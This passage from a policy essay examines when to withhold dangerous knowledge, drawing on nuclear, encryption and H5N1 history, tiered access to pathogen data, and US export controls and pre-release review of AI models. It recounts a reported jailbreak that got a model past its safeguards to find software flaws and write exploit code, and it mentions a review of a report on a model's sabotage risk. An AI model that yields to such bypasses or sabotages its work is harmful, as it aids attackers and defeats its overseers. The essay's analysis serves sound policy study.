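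If the charge is true, the attempt needed little money and no hacking, and the best security for weights would not have stopped it. According to the complaint, he also repeatedly used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a related problem with internal AI assistants, which may have access to much of a company's code and can reveal one compartment's secrets to someone in another. Giving every compartment the same assistant therefore undermines the separation between them.

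These cases can't show how often states steal AI research. Prosecutors only hear about thieves who make mistakes, and a company may prefer to deal with a leak quietly.

### Secrecy, safety research and outside scrutiny

Secrecy also keeps methods from people who would use them well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models both more useful commercially and easier to steer away from harmful behaviour. Keeping it secret would have set a hostile state back commercially, but it would also have denied other developers one of their main tools for preventing such behaviour.

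Developers can publish safety methods and withhold methods that only make training cheaper or models stronger. This works well for research such as tests for dangerous behaviour, but not for a technique like training on human feedback, which makes models both safer and more capable. The developer then has to judge whether making other companies' models safer is worth making them more capable too, and its commercial interests favour keeping the method secret.

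Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic may help a competitor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the company's tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey on the use of its models.

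A developer can have good reasons to withhold detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research. Publishing it would help every developer with enough chips, including those that work for states. But if the company withholds the evidence, the public can't check its conclusions. Withholding it also protects a commercial lead, so readers can't easily tell how much of the secrecy serves safety.

The usual approach is confidential review, in which a few outsiders see everything and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) commented publicly on both the redactions and the argument. Reviewers can also disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and questionably framed.

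This kind of review adds little risk of a leak when many employees already know the secret. In the earlier example, adding five reviewers to 200 staff raises the yearly chance of a leak from about 33% to 34%. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse reviewers altogether, though it is a better reason when only ten people know the method.

Confidential review still requires the public to trust the reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made this easier by stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted, so readers knew whether they were missing something important. By contrast, METR did not assess whether it was appropriate to leave the unpublished evidence out of Anthropic's report on automated research.

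The strictest compartments create a similar problem inside the company. A safety researcher who sees only one part of a training method may miss a danger in how the parts interact, and a potential whistleblower can't report a problem without seeing it. Access across compartments would solve this, but ISL5 rules it out for the most sensitive work. A developer at that level has to either make an exception for a few safety reviewers, who then become the best targets for a spy, or accept that nobody can check how its most dangerous methods work together.

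## Deciding which scientific knowledge to withhold

A company can protect a training method by continuing to keep it secret, but scientists normally publish their work. A researcher with a worrying result, the journal that receives it and the agency that funded it must each decide whether to make an exception. They can publish everything, publish the finding without the details, give the details only to vetted people, or classify the work. They can publish withheld work later but can't undo publication, which is a reason for caution. However, withholding work may delay vaccine developers and other defenders.

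*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details, sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which saves an adversary from searching through many poor options for a good one.

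Deleting a table from a paper removes a data hazard, but the paper's abstract still contains the idea. A public argument about the deletion may also create an attention hazard, since an adversary can guess that whatever officials try to hide is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He did not try to weigh such harms against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it.

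### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing the nuclear material they need, unless the government has declassified it. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains the government's theory that this information is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most official secrets begin when someone classifies a document. The government need not show that anyone classified or leaked the information, so a physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books has created a secret. Passing it on is illegal if the physicist has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, so the law is aimed largely at other states.

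The government relied on this theory in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Morland said that all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that some of it had never been public, and that public facts could become secret once someone put them together.

In March 1979, the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) barred a magazine from publishing the technical passages of an article on the hydrogen bomb, the first order of its kind that he knew of. He did not think the article would help an amateur: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He pointed out that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked part of how a chain reaction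 works, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also reasoned that society could later correct a wrongful restriction on the press but could not bring back the victims of a nuclear war.

The order failed because other people could find the same facts. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. When another newspaper printed a second letter, from a private citizen, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

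The government gained eight months at most. To get them, it stopped a magazine from publishing the article, kept the defendants from reading one of the judge's opinions, and probably drew far more attention to the secret than the article would have. Warren's description of the adversary was sensible, but he overestimated how long a court could keep the information from that adversary. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though a government that used it would be unlikely to admit it.

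By then, American officials had known for twelve years that physicists could design a simpler fission bomb from public sources. In 1964, Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates to produce a credible bomb design using only such sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the next year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published newly declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment, reports that the physicists could communicate with the committee monitoring them only in writing, so that nobody could reveal a secret through a facial expression. They finished the design by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work. An experienced weapons designer told them it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

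According to Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, the official report said there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons. That claim needs some qualification, because the three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, could use the laboratory's computers, and did not have to build anything. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project scientists had not known. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, Morland's subject, without test explosions, so the experiment does not show that it was equally easy to design.

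Making the plutonium would have been much harder than designing the bomb. The experiment's records put the necessary plant at about $60 million, or roughly $600 million in today's money. Running it would have taken several hundred people and about $10 million a year. A country can work on the design and the material at the same time, so:

time to a first weapon ≈ design time or production time, whichever is longer

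Suppose a country needs three years to design a nuclear weapon and six to produce the plutonium, and does both at the same time. Giving it a finished design saves it no time. If other governments block its equipment purchases and production takes ten years instead, the weapon is delayed by four years.

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Alliances, treaties, political choices and the difficulty of getting fissile material help explain the difference. Design secrecy can't explain much of it if three newcomers could work out a design in three years without classified information and Soviet spies could steal the Manhattan Project's design.

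Terrorists who stole plutonium would still need a weapon design. Robert Selden, one of the three physicists, later said that a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could develop a nuclear weapon. Design secrecy is therefore more useful against such a group than against a state with its own reactors. This also helps explain why, in the declassified records, the Department of Energy blacked out even the list of public works the physicists had consulted. Each work was available in a library, but another group could use the list to find the ones that mattered.

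### Encryption

Anyone who understands a published encryption method can write the software, which requires no scarce material like plutonium and costs nothing to copy. Congress noticed early on that secrecy in cryptography resembled nuclear secrecy. In the 96th Congress (1979 to 1981), the House Committee on Government Operations covered public cryptography and born-classified atomic data in one report.

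For most of the 1990s, the United States controlled strong encryption as if it were a weapon, mainly so that its intelligence agencies could go on reading foreign communications. American companies needed a licence to sell encryption products abroad. They could generally get one only if the product used short keys, typically of 40 bits. (A key is the secret number that unlocks a message.)

A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A hundred computers that each tried a million keys a second would get through all of them in about three hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so for a 128-bit key the same computers would need trillions of times the age of the universe.

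The export controls on encryption did little against foreign governments with their own mathematicians, and they soon failed against individuals too. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP, which quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Officials let people export printed books of computer code while restricting the same code on disk, so PGP's supporters printed the program, took the books to Europe and scanned them. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code he had written as a graduate student, and he won early rulings on free speech grounds. In January 2000, the government lifted most of the controls.

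Export controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, and an agency that intercepts millions of messages benefits when most people use weak defaults. But the controls harmed honest users, many of whom got security that a student could break, and American companies, which had to compete with foreign suppliers of stronger products. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

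### Fundamental research

During the Cold War, American officials also worried that Soviet bloc spies were collecting research from universities. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, nevertheless left nearly all of this research unrestricted. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. An agency that wants to control the results must classify them, and it must consider this before it awards the grant. It may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified work, except where a statute allows it.

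The directive drew on a study for the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a significant amount of American technology, but little of it through universities and open publication. Restricting them would therefore have barely slowed Soviet intelligence, while damaging the free exchange of ideas that American science relied on. The directive delayed the Soviet Union very little, but it gave scientists a clear rule they could check before starting work.

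In practice, the line is less clear. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive left the administration a loophole. More recently, the National Academies observed that "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not secret, has blurred the line.

Having only two options, classifying research or leaving it unrestricted, also works badly for unexpected discoveries. An agency can't classify them in advance, and classifying the results afterwards shuts out foreign doctors and laboratories that may need the information to protect people.

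### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as a model for flu in humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Until then, nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. The findings could help health agencies prepare for a natural pandemic, but they might also help someone start a pandemic.

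The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out details someone could use to repeat the work. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reports that only selected scientists would have received the full versions. The board had individuals, organisations and governments in mind, so it never had to say which of them the missing details would stop. Fouchier had already announced his results at a conference in Malta, so anyone interested knew that such a virus was possible, and redaction could protect only the data.

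After the researchers revised and clarified their papers, the board voted again. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote in March for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials assess the flu viruses then circulating. They also feared that other countries would share less with the United States if Americans withheld information about a disease that threatened everyone.

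The six who disagreed thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted that health agencies could use the data soon, because flu surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous new strain before it spread. The two sides disagreed mainly about facts, such as what a reader could do with the paper, and both wanted a secure way to share sensitive details with people who had a legitimate need for them. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reports that Michael Osterholm, a member who had voted to publish one of the papers, criticised the process that led to the reversal.

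Fouchier also needed an export permit from the Dutch government, under European rules against the spread of weapons. He applied under protest and received the permit in April 2012. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), a court later upheld the requirement because making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and therefore went beyond basic research. Fouchier objected that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need permits. According to a presentation hosted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), an appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015 because the lower court had no authority to rule.

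Kawaoka's paper came out in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, about half a year after the board first asked for redactions. The delay didn't stop anyone for long, and the dispute made the papers famous. The board concluded that agencies should look for such problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready. Early on, agencies can still change the experiment or decide not to fund it.

### The skill that papers do not carry

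A published method is dangerous only if someone can make it work, which often takes tacit knowledge (hands-on skill). The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed some of the programme's former scientists, found that moving production of one agent to a new site took years, even though the new site had written procedures and help from people who had done the work before.

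The cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with scientific training. Its sarin attacks killed people in Matsumoto and Tokyo, but its attempted biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison, attributed the failure partly to a lack of practical skill. But the cult was also secretive, hurried and badly managed, so it is hard to know how much the lack of skill mattered.

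Tacit knowledge may not explain why biological attacks are so rare. CGSR (2026), a workshop report from a research centre at Livermore, finds that technical barriers seem low and that the near-total absence of attacks has no good explanation, though the taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people often assume. If the taboo is the main barrier, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence of what a group that ignored it could do.

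*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, SecureBio, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Congress in 2025 that some language models outperform expert virologists on a test that includes tacit and visual knowledge. But in the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them.

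These findings can all be right, because "tacit knowledge" covers different things. Some of it just hasn't been written down, such as the usual reason a step fails. A model can put this into words and may be able to diagnose a problem from a photograph. Other tacit knowledge is physical, such as a steady hand, or depends on noticing something that a beginner would not think to mention. A written test measures the unwritten kind much better than the physical kind.

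Better AI tutoring makes it riskier to publish the details of a dangerous method. Suppose ten malicious people have the skill to use a certain method, and AI tutoring raises that number to a hundred. Withholding the method could then stop up to a hundred people instead of ten, provided none of them can get it elsewhere.

### Tiered access to pathogen data

In 2012, the advisory board had no middle option between publishing and withholding. Recent proposals try to create one for data that could train biological AI models. In 2025, biologists marked 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers have since endorsed controls on some biological data, warning that unrestricted access could help AI systems design or enhance dangerous viruses (Euronews, 2026). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield,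 Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposed narrow restrictions.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, divide data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
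| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or evade detection | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure facility |
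| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance, with the tightest monitoring |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and only results that pass a check can leave. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, but nobody has shown that the approach works for training large AI models.

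There is some evidence that leaving data out of training limits what a model can do. When the developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain virus data, the models did worse on virus tasks. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about such viruses improved. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) also found that filtering works but that retraining may undo it. Leaving out dangerous data therefore protects an open-weight model only while other people can't get the data and train the model on them.

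The same result shows a limit of the proposal, which covers only new data even though many virus sequences are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models will need expensive laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves to gain the most dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will grow and spread from sequences alone. If later models can predict the most dangerous traits this way, restricting new measurements will achieve much less.

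The controls would work best against a group that can adapt an AI model and build a virus but can't run thousands of measurements itself. A leading state could produce the data itself, and a lone novice couldn't use it. Bloomfield and colleagues do not estimate how many groups fall in between, though how useful the controls would be depends largely on that number.

Supporters of open science worry most about outbreaks. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, an essay from March 2026, applies the levels to the early months of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using data on the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the laboratory work on how the virus entered cells and evaded antibodies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would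 lift the restrictions for a serious outbreak, but in January nobody knew how serious this one would be. If infections doubled every week and a committee took three weeks to decide, infections would grow eightfold before researchers got the data.

An automatic rule would reduce the risk that slow officials delay a vaccine. For example, data on any newly discovered human virus could stay open for 90 days unless a board decided otherwise. However, people would copy some dangerous data before the board met, and nobody could get those copies back.

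Restrictions could also hurt ordinary research. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists complain that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and an independent Pathogen Data Board, so that the agency that funds research does not also police it. Their rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. They also want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform, because small laboratories couldn't afford their own. Even with that funding, restrictions could hurt scientists whose careers depend on other people using and citing their data.

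Controlled access can also open data that would otherwise stay closed. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes it partly because American biological data sit in separate collections that don't work together. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supports it for high-risk pathogen data. The Initiative has also proposed tiered access to biological AI tools, which *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes as a complementary approach. All of these schemes need other countries to adopt similar rules, since a laboratory abroad could make equivalent data public.

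### Who lacks only this piece?

Withholding a piece of knowledge stops only people who have everything else they need to cause harm, and only until they find it or work it out. Someone deciding whether to publish should ask who lacks only this piece and whether they could find it anyway.

| Knowledge | Who might lack only this | Could they find it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb design | A group with stolen nuclear material | Yes, with skilled physicists and a few years |
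| Hydrogen bomb principles | A state with fission weapons and heavy industry | Yes, much of it from published sources |
| Strong encryption | Almost anyone with a computer | Yes, by downloading it |
| Details of the H5N1 experiments | Trained virologists with a suitable laboratory | Probably, by doing similar experiments |
| New data on how dangerous virus variants behave | A group that can adapt AI models and build viruses, but not run large studies | Perhaps not for years, if the data don't leak |

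Withholding a piece of knowledge gains little for now if no potential attacker lacks only that piece. If some do but could find it within weeks, defenders should usually have it too. The case for withholding is strong when a plausible group of attackers lacks only that piece and would need years to find it. Even then, a journal can often publish the finding and withhold the data, while giving defenders access and setting a date to review the restriction.

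Better AI tutoring strengthens the case for withholding details, because it increases the number of people who lack only those details. But withholding them is less useful if a model can reconstruct them from published work. An agency could test for this in a secure facility by asking current models to fill the gap in a redacted paper. A small group should run this test before the research begins, if possible. The group should not publicize it, because a public search for the most dangerous missing detail would show an adversary where to look.

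## Choosing a legal instrument

Developers and journals can restrict only what they control, whereas a government can bind every developer in its territory and sometimes people abroad. But each legal instrument is designed for a particular kind of adversary and works badly against others, even when officials enforce it well.

| Instrument | Adversary it assumes | When it acts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
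| Export control | A foreign state, or someone who would supply one | Before an item or know-how reaches a foreigner | Hostile citizens, and foreigners with false identities |
| Licensing or review before release | Anyone who might misuse the model | Before release | Flaws that appear later, and developers outside the process |
| Duty to publish and follow a security plan | Whoever the developer chooses | Throughout development and use | Developers that choose an easy adversary |
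| Control of a physical chokepoint | Anyone who needs a scarce input | Before the sale of the input | Adversaries who already have the input or need very little of it |

### Export control

An export control requires a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use items cover information as well as equipment. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A company may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer can read a colleague's design. Rozenshtein (2026) indicates in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on model weights would affect staff who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

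The rule makes some sense against a state that recruits or pressures its own nationals abroad. But nationality is a crude sign of loyalty. Oscar Seborer, who gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb, was an American.

Instead of publishing a rule, the department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing broader public restrictions.

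The Biden administration made the first attempt to control AI models with export controls in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but it did not cover published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because of the burden on companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the administration also adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

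That rule covered a sensible asset, since a state with enough chips could use a copy of the weights at once. But a licence requirement restricts companies that openly send weights abroad and doesn't prevent theft, so stopping an intelligence service would also have required strong security.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw it and had provided no details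 of the threat.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order suspended access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including those employed by the company. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

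Two weeks later, the department allowed more than 100 trusted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

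The company had meanwhile trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier succeeds over 99% of the time, but that it wrongly flags routine coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

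### The government's case

The government never published the order or its evidence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. So the order named a much more specific adversary than "foreign nationals".

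David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence. By his account, reported in Fortune (2026), a trusted partner found the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and they reluctantly imposed the control after he refused. Rozenshtein adds that Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. A headline in the Tom's Hardware article *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* refers to reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. If accurate, these reports would make the fear of foreign intelligence more concrete.

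Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed no unusual capability. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

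Both accounts could be largely accurate. Anthropic measured what the bypass had produced, while officials may have worried about what else it could give access to. Fortune (2026) reports that officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not comparable threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That would explain why the government treated Fable 5 differently from weaker models that could do the same small task.

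An emergency shutdown can be reasonable before anyone knows who is right. Suppose it costs users $100 million a day, and a serious bypass would cause $2 billion of damage a day. The shutdown is worth it if the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds 5%. Officials with a credible warning and only hours to decide could easily put the chance above that. But testing can quickly lower their estimate, so the case for continuing the shutdown should have depended on the results. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

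The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an official who thought Anthropic had known that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely, but it maintains that the government explicitly approved the release.

There are other explanations for the order. The Council on Foreign Relations describes claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and that the order continued a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. The government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist during that dispute earlier in the year. Without the evidence behind the order, outsiders can't tell how much these matters influenced it.

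### Nationality as a stand-in for hostility

A flaw in a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to misuse the model, regardless of nationality. If a model has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign nationals, and 100 users want to misuse it, a perfectly enforced nationality ban would exclude 60 million people but stop only 60 misusers, assuming misusers are equally common among foreign nationals and other users. A repaired classifier that stops each misuser with 99% probability would leave one on average. Honest users would keep their accounts, although the classifier would block some of their requests.

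The ban looks more effective against foreign military intelligence, because its officers are nearly all foreign nationals. But Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, according to Axios. The order extended the block to people in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. An intelligence service that had evaded the existing block by posing as an American company could pass a nationality check with the same false identity. The fraudulent accounts behind the distillation campaigns suggest that this is practical on a large scale.

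The order did stop such a service from using Fable 5, but only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written and had to exclude Americans too. In effect, the government used a rule about foreigners to recall a product. An open recall order would have given the same immediate protection without implying that a Canadian hospital was more of a threat than an American criminal.

The order also fitted Mythos 5 poorly. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and it gave little to the defenders approved for Mythos 5, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. They still lost access for two weeks. The exemption on 26 June matched the threat better because it depended on a person's employer, and it covered the employer's foreign staff. However, Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", which makes such access hard to rely on.

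An agreed measure of jailbreak severity would help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. But officials shouldn't simply adopt a scale that developers write to judge their own products.

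### Whether access counts as an export

The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power under the 2018 law. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to extend the regulation into a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide.

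Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling. The weights are the clearest case, but Fable 5's customers never receive them, so a control on them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people needed to fix the safeguards. The model's dangerous answers might count as controlled information, but officials would have to show that the filters were failing. Access to the running model is the weakest case, because in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as not being an export.

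In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether freely available models had the same capability and whether officials had tested them against the same standard. They also asked what evidence supported the fear of military intelligence use, and what would lead the department to lift the requirement.

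A government that chooses export control for a hosted model therefore risks losing in court and imposing a poorly targeted restriction. Export control is attractive because it is fast. One letter was enough to get a product removed within hours.

### Review before release

A licensing system bars a developer from releasing a model until an official approves it. A review without the power to block release gives officials time to test the model and prepare defences. Both can address misuse by people of any nationality, because reviewers examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

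Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. The order rules out using the review provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

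The delay matters because rivals keep working. If an equivalent open-weight model will appear in five months, a full 30-day wait uses up about a fifth of the time outside defenders could have used the model before then. A developer can reduce this loss by doing its own final tests during the review. That may be difficult, because officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

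Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Sources told Axios that it covers closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. These measures address theft and insider threats, and the tests address later misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

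The framework leaves out open-weight models, even though review before release is most valuable for them because nobody can recall the weights afterward. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told industry they were considering extending the framework to these models. However, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech, as computer code did in the encryption cases of the 1990s. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

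Chinese developers have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Making the review compulsory would cover an American company that refuses to take part, but it would not stop a laboratory in China from publishing weights there.

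### Has the United States created a licensing system?

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the argument at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. In his view, no single step created a licence, but the June order showed companies what might happen if they resisted. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

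The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, before the framework existed. An administration official also gave the argument some support by telling Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. But the executive order expressly disclaims licensing, and a company that declines the review breaks no published rule.

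Conner is probably right about the most capable closed American models, since their developers now have good reason to treat a request as an instruction. The description doesn't fit open-weight models, which the framework doesn't cover. The Anthropic case also doesn't show what happens to a company that declines to take part, because Anthropic had worked with the government before launch. It got into trouble for refusing to withdraw a model that officials had already had the chance to test.

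A formal licence would at least come with written criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Developers now face much of the burden of licensing without those protections, and the public can't check which adversary the reviewers have in mind. The good reasons for classifying the hacking tests hardly apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the list of officials who decide. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

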